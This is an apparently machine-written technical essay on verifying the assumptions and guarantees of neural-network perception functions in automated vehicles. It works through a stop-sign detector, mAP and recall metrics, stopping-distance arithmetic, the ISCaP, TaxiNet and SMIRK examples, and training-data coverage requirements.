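# Verifying what a learned perception function assumes and guarantees, from the trained model and its training data

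## The contract between a perception function and the system around it

A perception function is the part of an automated system that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings. In a car, it might take a camera image and return a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. Other components use that list to plan and brake. Many perception functions are now neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand. Their safety is hard to assess because conventional safety engineering checks a program against a written specification, and a trained network usually has none.

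Training works by repeated correction. People draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and name each one. The network, which holds millions of adjustable numbers called weights, makes a prediction for an image. A formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the human label, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. For example, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a detector for ten classes of road object on 70,000 driving images and went through the whole set a hundred times. After training, everything the network has learned about pedestrians is in its weights, which nobody can read as rules.

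Writing the rules down beforehand is no easier. A stop sign is a red octagon with a white word on it, but it may be faded, tilted, half hidden by a branch or lit from behind by a low sun, and a picture of one on an advertising board does not count. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, observe that a precise specification is often impossible for such tasks, and that this is why engineers use machine learning for them. Testing every input is also infeasible. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values, as Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) calculate in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. The missing specification is a practical problem because unit tests and modular design both depend on one, as *Correcting Learning-based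 Perception for Safety* (2026) points out.

The running example here is a stop-sign detector for an automated car. It comes from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which works through an application of a road-vehicle standard on AI safety. The detector receives frames from a video camera and returns a box and a class label for each traffic sign it finds. Its output updates a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to work out what the car should do.

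### Errors and scores

The detector can miss a sign that is there, report one that is not, put the box in the wrong place, or attach the wrong class to a well-placed box. A missed stop sign may send the car straight through a junction, while a false one may make it brake for no reason, which Hawkins notes can lead to rear-end collisions and sudden overtaking. The car may also brake abruptly on the motorway if it misplaces an exit-lane sign and assigns it to its own lane. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, also treats duplicate boxes, and boxes wrong in both place and class, as separate error types.

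The accuracy of a predicted box's position is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted one is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 square pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detection counts as correct at a common threshold of 0.5. For a distant sign of 20 by 20 pixels, the same 10-pixel error gives an IoU of 200/600, or 0.33, and the detection fails. This counts as two errors, a false box and a missed sign.

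The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report. If test images contain 200 stop signs and the detector finds 188, the miss rate is 6% and the recall, its complement, is 94%. Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so evaluators also use precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. If the detector drew 235 boxes to find those 188 signs, its precision is 80%. Raising recall tends to lower precision, because an engineer who accepts boxes with lower confidence will find more signs but also raise more false alarms.

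Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes this trade-off in one number. The evaluator sorts all boxes of one class by confidence and works down the list, recording precision and recall after each box. Suppose the test set holds two stop signs and the detector returns three boxes, which are right, wrong and right in descending order of confidence. Precision is 1 when recall reaches 0.5, and 0.67 when recall reaches 1. The area under the stepped precision-recall curve, 0.5 × 1 plus 0.5 × 0.67, gives an average precision of 0.83 for stop signs. If speed-limit signs score 0.60, the mean over the two classes is 0.72.

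A detector that scored 0.50 on stop signs and 0.93 on speed limits would also have an mAP of 0.72, but it would be much worse at a junction. Bolya and colleagues object more broadly that mAP mixes error types together and ignores how much each one matters in a given application, since a doctor looking for tumours can correct an imprecise box by hand but a robot gripper cannot. The number also depends on the IoU threshold. Some evaluations fix it at 0.5, and others follow the COCO image benchmark and average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The terminology varies too. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that COCO makes no distinction between AP and mAP. A safety requirement that uses mAP therefore needs to specify at least the IoU threshold and the list of classes.

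### What the contract contains

Software engineers have long annotated each component of a system with assumptions on its inputs and guarantees on its outputs. Two components fit together when the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the next. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) traces the history of this approach.

Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of this with a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle guarantees that speed falls to zero within three seconds if the perception function outputs "red". The contract for the network guarantees that the output is "red" if the image shows a red light. Establishing both contracts establishes the safety property for the whole car, without having to analyse the brakes and network together. The brake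 contract is ordinary engineering, so all the difficulty lies in the contract for the network.

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann recommended contracts for machine learning in automated driving in 2017. They reasoned that nobody can list the correct output for every input, but engineers can state constraints that the output must respect, as Burton (2022) restates it in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. A typical guarantee in the 2017 proposal is to locate persons from a given distance, with a given sideways accuracy and given rates of misses and false alarms. The proposal sorts the assumptions behind such a guarantee into three groups.

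- Assumptions about the operating environment, such as which types of object occur and how often.
- Assumptions about the attributes of the inputs, for example that the camera resolves enough detail to show a person 100 metres away.
- Assumptions about the potential of the learning method: that the chosen kind of network could reach the required performance at all, given suitable settings and training data.

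Much of the environmental group overlaps with what vehicle engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather, light and speed in which the system is meant to operate. For the stop-sign detector, the ODD would specify whether the car drives in fog and how thick the fog may be.

Guarantees need the same care. Burton argues that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too loose unless it specifies what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate. Besides the task definition and permitted error rates, he lists robustness to small input changes, such as sensor noise or a shift in the light, and confidence scores that match accuracy, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

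A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The contract lets this argument be split into two parts. The part about the trained model can focus on whether the model meets its guarantees. The part about the whole vehicle has to show that the assumptions are valid and that the guarantees are strong enough to prevent accidents. The safety reviewer, who may be an independent assessor, an authority or an internal board, has to find both parts convincing.

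### The formulas

Burton and colleagues put the contract into symbols in 2019, with the caution that they meant the formulas to illustrate the argument and not to form a complete mathematical model. Write I for the set of all possible inputs, i for one of them, and M(i) for the output of the trained model on that input. The ideal would be a model that always matches the truth T:

for every i in I: M(i) = T(i)

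No detector achieves this, and a safe car does not require it. The contract asks for less:

for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Under the contract, whenever an input satisfies the assumptions A, the output satisfies the guarantee G for that input. If A limits the fog to a certain density, the contract does not cover a frame taken in thicker fog.

In an earlier draft of the same paper, Burton and colleagues also write out the negation:

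there is an i in I such that A(i) holds and G(i, M(i)) does not

An input that satisfies the assumption A but violates the guarantee is a counterexample, and testers can use the formula to search for one. For example, a single frame in which the detector misses a stop sign in fog refutes the contract as it stands, unless the fog is thicker than A permits.

Since every practical detector misses something, the strict contract is almost always false. The 2019 paper therefore moves to a probabilistic form, in which the guarantee must hold with more than a stated probability, given that the assumptions hold:

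probability of G(i, M(i)), given A(i) > required contract performance

Relaxing the guarantee to "95% of frames" requires a distribution over inputs, because the percentage has no meaning without one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) stresses that a trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. The stop-sign detector therefore either meets its guarantee on a given frame or does not, and chance enters only through which frames the car happens to encounter.

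Burton makes the distribution explicit. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs in operation. The model is then acceptable if

(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) ÷ (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ the acceptance criterion

He adds that for a system as complex as an automated car this distribution "can never be perfectly characterized". Engineers can compute the fraction of recorded inputs satisfying A that result in failure. This fraction gives every recorded frame equal weight, so it matches the formula only if the recordings have the same distribution of inputs as the road.

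Herd and colleagues broke down their detector's performance on people by weather and time of day, and their results show how much this matters.

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.23 |

The pooled figure is based on almost 25,000 people, but it depends on the mix of weather in one dataset. On these figures, the same network on a shuttle on a foggy coast would detect about 44% of pedestrians if it met half of them in clear daylight and half in fog at dawn or dusk. (The fog figure comes from 22 people, too few for a precise estimate.) Herd and colleagues address this dependence by giving each situation its own guarantee and combining the guarantees according to how often each situation is expected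 to occur. The contract then lists the expected frequencies as assumptions, which a reviewer can dispute. Any contract that includes a probability relies on such an operating profile, whether or not the profile is written down.

The 2017 groups of assumptions do not fit this notation neatly. A(i) is a test that one input passes or fails, such as "the image is sharp enough." "Stop signs occur about twice per mile" describes a population of inputs, so it belongs in P. The claim that the learning method has enough potential belongs in neither A nor P because it concerns the development process. Engineers have to support it there by justifying the choice of network and training method.

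### Two ways a contract can mislead

A contract is an "if … then" statement, and the easiest way to make one true is to narrow the assumption A in its "if" part. Almost any detector will keep its guarantee if A covers only clean, unobstructed signs that face the camera in full daylight. If A is so narrow that no input satisfies it, the contract holds for every model.

Narrow assumptions can also arise in good faith, when a method can't handle broader ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe an analysis of a drone collision-avoidance network with five inputs that proved 177 guarantees, each valid only inside one region of the input space. One guarantee is that the network gives the advisory "clear of conflict" for every input within a distance of 0.28 of a particular point, after scaling. They propose similar regions, built around training images, for a traffic-light classifier, but a proof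 about images very close to one photograph may not apply to the next light the car meets. They therefore call for run-time guards that detect inputs outside the proven regions and trigger a fail-safe action.

The denominator of Burton's fraction is the share of operation in which the assumptions hold, so it provides a simple check for a guarantee that rarely applies. If that share is 2%, a 99% guarantee does not cover the other 98% of driving, and a safety case that cites the 99% should also state the 2%.

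The other danger is an assumption that nobody can check while the car is driving. Pai analyses an aircraft system that detects no-entry signs beside taxiways, and to keep the illustration simple he assumes that the scene contains no other objects "that could be mistaken" for such a sign. This is reasonable for a derivation on paper, but in operation it would be close to circular, because which objects could be mistaken for a sign depends on the network's mistakes, and the network is the only component that observes the scene.

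An assumption about occlusion can cause a similar problem. Suppose the stop-sign contract applies when at most half the sign is out of view. To check this on the road, the car must know that a sign is there and how large it is, but the check matters when the detector has missed the sign. A map of sign positions would help, but the car would then also have to assume that the map is current. By contrast, the car can test an assumption about image quality on every frame without knowing what the frame shows. In the Hawkins example, a pre-processing step can reject frames that are too dark or too noisy, or that show dead pixels, and the rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state.

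Fixing one fault tends to worsen the other. Engineers can widen the assumptions so that the car rarely leaves them, but then they must show that the guarantee holds for harder inputs. If they narrow the assumptions again, they need a reliable way to detect, at speed, that the car has left them.

### Three questions about any piece of evidence

A contract can fail in three places, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

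The model question is whether the trained model meets the guarantee when the assumptions hold. For example, if the stop-sign contract permits moderate fog, the detector should find the signs in moderate fog. The data question is whether the images used for training and testing reflect the assumptions. In this case, they should contain enough moderate fog, including in realistic combinations with rain, darkness and dirt. The world question is whether the assumptions hold where the car drives. The fog on its route may sometimes be thicker than the contract allows, or the signs there may look different from the ones in the images.

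Any combination of good and poor answers is possible. A detector may pass every test because the test set contains no fog, in which case a poor answer to the data question is mistaken for a good answer to the model question. A highway authority may introduce a new design of sign, which changes the world but not the model or its test results. Retraining may repair a model's weakness in fog, but it does not change the fog on the route.

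Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee established by analysis concerns a model and the data and other artefacts behind it. It holds for a real system in a real environment only if the assumptions connecting the model and artefacts to that system and environment are true. Their standard example is the assumption of "no distribution shift", that observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data used in design, which links the question about the data to the question about the world.

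Researchers often don't state how a system's guarantees depend on its perception function. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance published between 2014 and 2024. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up 8.5% of the tags they assigned, compared with 53.8% for assumptions about the mathematical model of the system. Safety was the most common guarantee, but safety guarantees were less often based on assumptions about perception than guarantees of feasibility or performance were. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. Many published safety results may therefore depend on a perception function working well, without stating a testable condition for it.

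## From vehicle hazards to numbers a detector can be tested against

A guarantee's threshold should follow from what the vehicle needs to be safe. For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins starts with a safety analysis of the whole car, which sets how many stop signs the detector may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that limit by the number of stop signs along those miles gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but if, for example, the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car met two stop signs per mile, the detector could miss one sign in 2,000.

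The detector works on single frames, though, and each sign appears in many frames as the car approaches. The system architect therefore has to decide how many frames of detection the car needs, and how far from the sign it needs them. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

- The detector correctly detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
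- Where the planned path has no stop sign, the detector does not report one, subject to a limit of 99% per frame.
- The system places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The example doesn't show the arithmetic connecting the permitted misses per 1,000 miles to these numbers, so a safety reviewer has to check whether they are consistent.

### The speed hidden in 80 metres

A car travels some distance before its brakes act, and then more while it slows down. At speed v, with a delay t and a constant deceleration a, the total is:

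stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

With a delay of one second and braking at 5 m/s², a car at 72 km/h (20 m/s) needs 20 + 40 = 60 metres to stop. At 90 km/h it needs 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 metres, so a detector that detects each sign at 80 metres detects it too late. Detection at 80 metres is early enough only up to about 85 km/h.

Hawkins wants the car to stop comfortably and to allow for its worst braking performance on a bad road. If the car brakes at a gentler 2 m/s², 80 metres is enough only up to 58 km/h. The 80-metre figure therefore depends on assumptions about speed, road surface and delay, and the contract should state them. Otherwise an operator could raise the service's speed limit without noticing that the detector's guarantee no longer ensures the car can stop in time.

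The distance also has to leave time for the decision component to confirm the sign. At 72 km/h the car covers the stretch from 80 to 60 metres in one second, and a camera running at ten frames per second delivers ten frames in that time.

The 95% requirement counts these ten frames the same as any others. A car that waits 20 seconds at the stop line collects another 200 frames of a large, close sign. The detector could miss the sign in all ten early frames, find it in every later one, and still score above 95%. A better requirement would set a separate rate for each band of distance.

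### Repairing the false-detection requirement

The second requirement is that the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this forbids only a false detection rate above 99%, so a detector that reported a sign in half of all frames without one would comply. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of the frames without a sign.

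Limiting the share of empty frames with a false detection is not enough, because the effect on the car also depends on how the false detections are distributed. At ten frames per second, a false detection in 1% of frames means an average of one every ten seconds, or 360 per hour. If they are scattered, the decision component can discard them because each appears in only one frame. If they all come from the same advertising board, the car may brake every time it passes the board. A usable requirement would therefore also limit the number of times per 1,000 miles that false detections last long enough to trigger the brakes.

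### The translation into mean average precision

Hawkins next converts the three safety requirements into two machine learning requirements that developers can use during training and testing. The first is an mAP of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. The second is that the detector must keep this score over a list of conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
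| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

These levels form 1,728 combinations. The requirement leaves open whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each of them or only on average, although a separate data requirement calls for samples of every viable combination. "High" fog also needs a definition in metres of visibility, because no camera can find a sign at 80 metres if drivers can see only 50.

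Hawkins acknowledges that developers must show that the 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements, but there are several reasons to doubt that they could.

A detector's average precision can be as high as the highest recall it reaches, but no higher. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 stop signs, ranks all of them above any false box, and misses the other ten. Its average precision of 0.90 passes, but its recall of 90% fails the 95% requirement. Average precision also summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, while the car runs with only one.

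The effect appears in the pedestrian detector that *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) tested on simulated camera images. For pedestrians partly outside the edge of the image, the detector's average precision was 0.92 on the developers' test data, but it found only 78% of them at the confidence threshold the developers had chosen for the car.

Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on the share of test frames that contain a sign. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and raises a false alarm in 1% of frames without one. If half of 1,000 test frames contain a sign, it makes 475 correct detections and 5 false ones, so its precision is 99%. If only 20 of the 1,000 frames contain a sign, as on an ordinary road, it makes 19 correct detections and about 10 false ones, and its precision falls to 66%. The detector is equally safe in both tests, but its mAP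 may pass in only one of them.

The position requirement translates least well into mAP, which depends on position only through the IoU threshold, and Hawkins does not specify that threshold. At the common value of 0.5, a box of the right size may be off sideways by up to a third of the sign's width. For a sign 75 centimetres wide, that is 25 centimetres, well within the 1.2 metres.

If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, an IoU of 0.5 can allow a large error. A box centred on the sign, with 71% of the sign's width and height, has an IoU of 0.5 and makes a sign at 80 metres appear to be 113 metres away. Keeping that error below 1.2 metres would take an IoU of about 0.97.

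Hawkins proposes to show that any box that fails the IoU test also violates the distance requirement. Safety depends on the converse, that every box that violates the distance requirement fails the IoU test.

Developers can still use mAP to compare candidate models. For the safety case, they would do better to test the three requirements directly by measuring recall at the chosen confidence threshold, false alarms per empty frame, and position error in metres.

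### From frames to signs

A detector that meets the 95% requirement may miss a sign in 5% of frames. The car's safety depends on how often the detector misses the same sign in all ten of the frames that matter. The probability of that is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, if misses are independent across frames, but it is 5% if the detector always detects a sign in either all ten frames or none.

At two signs per mile, the first figure means practically no missed signs in the lifetime of any fleet, while the second means 100 missed signs per 1,000 miles. Both detectors have the same miss rate per frame, so the 95% requirement cannot distinguish them.

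Real detectors lie in between. Suppose 1% of signs are so faded or oddly mounted that the detector never sees them, and it misses the rest at random in about 4% of frames. The miss rate per frame is again 5%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is 1%, almost all of it due to the bad signs. The car would then miss 20 signs per 1,000 miles. Successive frames show the same sign, in the same weather, through the same lens, so the assumption that misses are independent needs evidence. Whether they are independent also affects how many frames a test needs. A requirement per sign, such as "the detector finds 1,999 of 2,000 signs before the car reaches 60 metres", avoids the assumption.

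The same reasoning applies to a second sensor. If a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, each miss 5% of objects independently, both miss the same object 0.25% of the time. Suppose instead that a tenth of driving time is in fog, and that each sensor misses 41% of objects in fog and 1% otherwise. Each still misses 5% overall, but both miss the same object 1.7% of the time, almost seven times the 0.25% rate, even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather.

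A second source of information helps most when its errors have different causes from the detector's. Hawkins mentions combining the detector with the car's GPS location, which indicates how likely a stop sign is at that place and is not affected by fog.

The benefit also depends on how the system combines the sensors' outputs. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, fusion reduces misses but adds false alarms. In SMIRK, the braking system that Borg and colleagues built, the radar must detect an object and the camera must then recognize a pedestrian before the system brakes. This reduces false alarms, but a miss by either sensor prevents braking.

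### A formal link between crashes and missed frames

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue that safety cases usually lack the step from a crash rate to a detection rate. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies this step. Its top claim is that perception errors cause a crash with no more than a stated probability, assuming every other component works as designed.

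The template divides this claim into "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern, the probability of a crash is the product of three factors:

P(crash, given the scenario and the errors) × P(errors, given the scenario) × P(scenario)

Simulation can supply the first factor, and the vehicle's hazard analysis supplies the third. The second depends on the detector. Engineers split this factor by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or low sun. They then use a "linking expression" to calculate the probability of a sequence of errors from the miss rate per frame.

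Salay and colleagues analyze a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes lidar data at ten frames per second, and a tracker remembers each object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Using physics and simulation, they find that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames, and the approach lasts at most 55 frames. To be cautious, they treat every approach with 14 misses as a crash.

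They measured the miss rate on KITTI, a public set of driving data recorded in and around Karlsruhe, counting only misses of the car directly ahead. These are the misses that matter in the scenario, whereas mAP would also count a missed car parked across the street. The results, with upper limits at 99% confidence, were as follows:

| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Probability of 14 or more misses |
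|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the probability of a dangerous sequence is about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres, which gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame of driving, or about one crash per 5,000 kilometres. The actual rate may be lower, but this bound is far too high for a safety case.

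Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the bound, although the detector missed fewer cars in them than in other scenes. Their upper limit is high only because the test included just 67 crowded frames. Testing on more crowded frames might therefore reduce the bound considerably without any change to the detector.

The linking expression's weak point is again its assumption of independence. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognized one in every 1,000 stopped cars, those cars alone would make a dangerous sequence ten times as likely as their bound allows. They suggest using separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars.

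ISCaP makes the argument easier to update for a new version of the detector, because only the miss rates at the bottom change and engineers can recalculate everything above them. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in automotive perception for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They report that documented accuracy thresholds often lag behind the software, and that a sensor upgrade can leave sensor fusion miscalibrated when teams postpone the update.

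### Working backwards from the controller

ISCaP still requires engineers to identify the dangerous sequences of errors themselves. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates these sequences from the rest of the system, without analysing the network.

One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle in degrees between its heading and the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft is safe as long as it stays within 8 metres of the line and its heading stays within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

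The method proceeds in steps.

1. Engineers model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states. In the simplest version, there are three bands of position and three of heading.
2. They check that the aircraft is safe if the network is always right, which exposes faults in the controller.
3. They then let the network output anything at all, and mark every state in which the aircraft leaves the safe range.
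4. An algorithm works backwards from these states and also marks those from which no later output of the network can prevent the violation.
5. It removes the marked states. What remains describes every sequence of outputs that keeps the aircraft safe.

The result is called the weakest assumption because it excludes only networks that can lead to a safety violation. Any network whose outputs conform to it keeps the modelled aircraft safe.

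Some of the permitted outputs are wrong. When the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres to one side of the centre line and has turned between about 12 and 35 degrees, the network may report the correct bands for position and heading. It may also report that the aircraft is near the centre line or that it is pointing straight ahead, but not both. The controller gives the same steering command in all three cases, so the error has no effect.

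The same idea would improve the stop-sign requirement. Suppose the decision component brakes after three detections in a row, and must get them in the ten frames between 80 and 60 metres. A detector that finds the sign in seven of those frames still fails if it misses every third one, while three detections are enough if they are consecutive. The condition therefore has to be written as a rule about sequences rather than a percentage of frames.

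The calculation is fast for a system of this size. When position is divided into three bands, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, and the algorithm reduced it to a 7-state assumption in 0.08 seconds. With 101 bands, it reduced 92,709 states to 301 in 81.5 seconds on a laptop. Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that more complex systems may produce too many states to analyse.

Whether the network satisfies the assumption is a separate question, and they consider a formal proof infeasible. They instead propose checking the network's outputs during operation and aborting when a sequence violates the assumption. Because the aircraft's true position is unknown during operation, this monitor can use only the network's estimates, which makes it stricter than the full assumption.

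They measured the network's errors on 11,108 images to find out how often the monitor would intervene. The probability of an abort approached 1 as the taxiing time increased, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In their published model of these errors, the network recognizes the middle position band correctly in 96% of cases, but one of the outer bands in only 32%. Its estimates are therefore worst where the aircraft most needs correction. The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe, but it aborts almost every long run, so an airline could hardly use it.

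### The thresholds in SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians on simulated rural roads, including its requirements, data and test results. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The camera has to recognize a pedestrian when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in that time, which fits the 80 metres in the requirements.

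The detector alone produced too many false alarms, so the developers added a "safety cage". Its main part is a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. An independent team then tested both versions on simulated people and objects that the developers had not used:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognized within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
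| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

A further requirement limits the position error to 50 centimetres, and the largest error in the test was 12.8.

One of the system's requirements is that 99% of runs of five frames must be good, which permits 1% to fail. Borg and colleagues tested against a limit of 3% and concluded that the system meets all its requirements. By the stated limit, neither version meets every requirement, because the version with the safety cage fails on runs of frames and the version without it fails on false detections.

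The requirement on runs of frames is still the most useful of the four, because it reveals misses that cluster. The detector alone missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrian images within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, two or more would fall within the same five frames about 0.002% of the time, but the observed rate is 0.13%, some seventy times higher. The safety cage makes clustering worse by design, since an object it rejects once stays rejected in all later frames.

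Borg and colleagues took most of the thresholds from earlier work. The 93% comes from an example in published assurance guidance, and they adapted other limits from research on pedestrian detection. They checked the four-second trigger against braking distances, but did not derive the detection rates from a tolerable number of accidents. That link matters because prompt recognition did not always prevent a collision. In tests of the whole system, SMIRK recognized the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 planned pedestrian scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, which began with the person only 15 or 20 metres away.

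### Thresholds taken from human sight

A threshold can also be based on what people can see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change in an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either. This offers a way to justify the limits in the stop-sign example, where nobody has explained why the conditions end at "high" fog or 50% obscuration.

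Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. They had altered the images in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. They measured each alteration on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1, for the loss of all visual information. Under their requirement, a network must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, up to the level of alteration at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. That limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.91 for noise and 0.48 for random changes of colour.

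They then tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with added noise. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, but given the uncertainty, the drop could have been about 1.5 points. The network failed because the test could not rule out a decline, which is the right criterion for failure when the result is used as safety evidence.

A larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared networks with 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image corruption. No network matched human performance over the whole range.

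Both experiments tested classification, where the network only names what is in the picture. A stop-sign detector must also find the sign, often when it is a few pixels wide. The experiments' scale of visual change applies to effects such as noise and blur but, as Shen and colleagues note, not to geometric changes. The limits also depend on the images: for frost, Hu and colleagues found a limit of 0.84 on one image collection and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution. Engineers would have to repeat the experiment with road scenes from the car's own camera.

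A requirement of this kind also needs a minimum level of accuracy. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a network classifies only a third of the images correctly but still satisfies the requirement, because its accuracy is the same on the original and altered images.

For fog, Hawkins also requires the detector to spot stop signs at least as well as a competent driver. This is a different test from an mAP of 0.90, and it would require measuring how well drivers spot signs in the same fog. Drivers also have several seconds to look and can slow down when they see poorly, so a detector that only equals human eyesight in thick fog is not safe in a car that keeps driving at 72 km/h.

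## Whether the training data covers the assumed conditions

To make a network recognise half-hidden stop signs, a developer collects and labels images of them instead of writing a rule, so the requirement is recorded only in the training data. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe this as replacing a detailed software specification with representative datasets. The training set is therefore part of the specification. If it contains no stop signs in thick fog, nothing in training corrects the network for missing them. The network may still find them, since trained networks often handle inputs somewhat unlike their examples, but nobody has specified how it should behave in fog.

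Each assumption in the contract needs a matching requirement on the data. Suppose the contract covers fog down to a visibility of 100 metres. Before anyone can check the images against that assumption, the developers have to record the visibility for each image and decide how many stop signs in fog are enough, and at what distances. They might require at least 500 stop signs in visibility of 100 to 200 metres, with at least 200 of them more than 50 metres from the car. Anyone with the image records can then count the signs to check whether the data meets the requirement.

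The method behind the stop-sign example is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevance is the match between the data and the place and equipment for which the system is meant, so aerial photographs of roads are irrelevant to a car's camera. Completeness means that the data contains all the conditions in the requirements, and coverage is the figure that measures it. Balance concerns how the samples are distributed over classes or conditions. (Accuracy is mostly a matter of labels, which the next section takes up.)

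A dataset can be balanced on one attribute but not on others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, and including equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have corrected that imbalance.

### The stop-sign detector's data requirements

Hawkins sets four requirements on relevance, balance and completeness, and describes how the developers checked each one.

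| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| The images are representative of those from the vehicle's own camera | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and the resolution identical |
| All signs in the images are found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, and the developers removed signs that the UK does not use |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | The developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
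| Every viable combination of the six features has samples | The developers found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

A strict reviewer would send back all four, though some of the faults are easier to repair than others.

Identical resolution is weak evidence that two cameras are interchangeable, because lenses, exposure, colour processing and height above the road also differ. Hawkins's note to the requirement mentions the mounting position, but the check does not address it. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which proposes a design process for urban driving datasets, treats the sensor configuration as part of a dataset's description and warns that algorithms trained on passenger-car data can transfer less well to a different viewpoint. The developers could settle this by fitting both cameras to one car, driving past a few hundred signs and comparing the miss rates.

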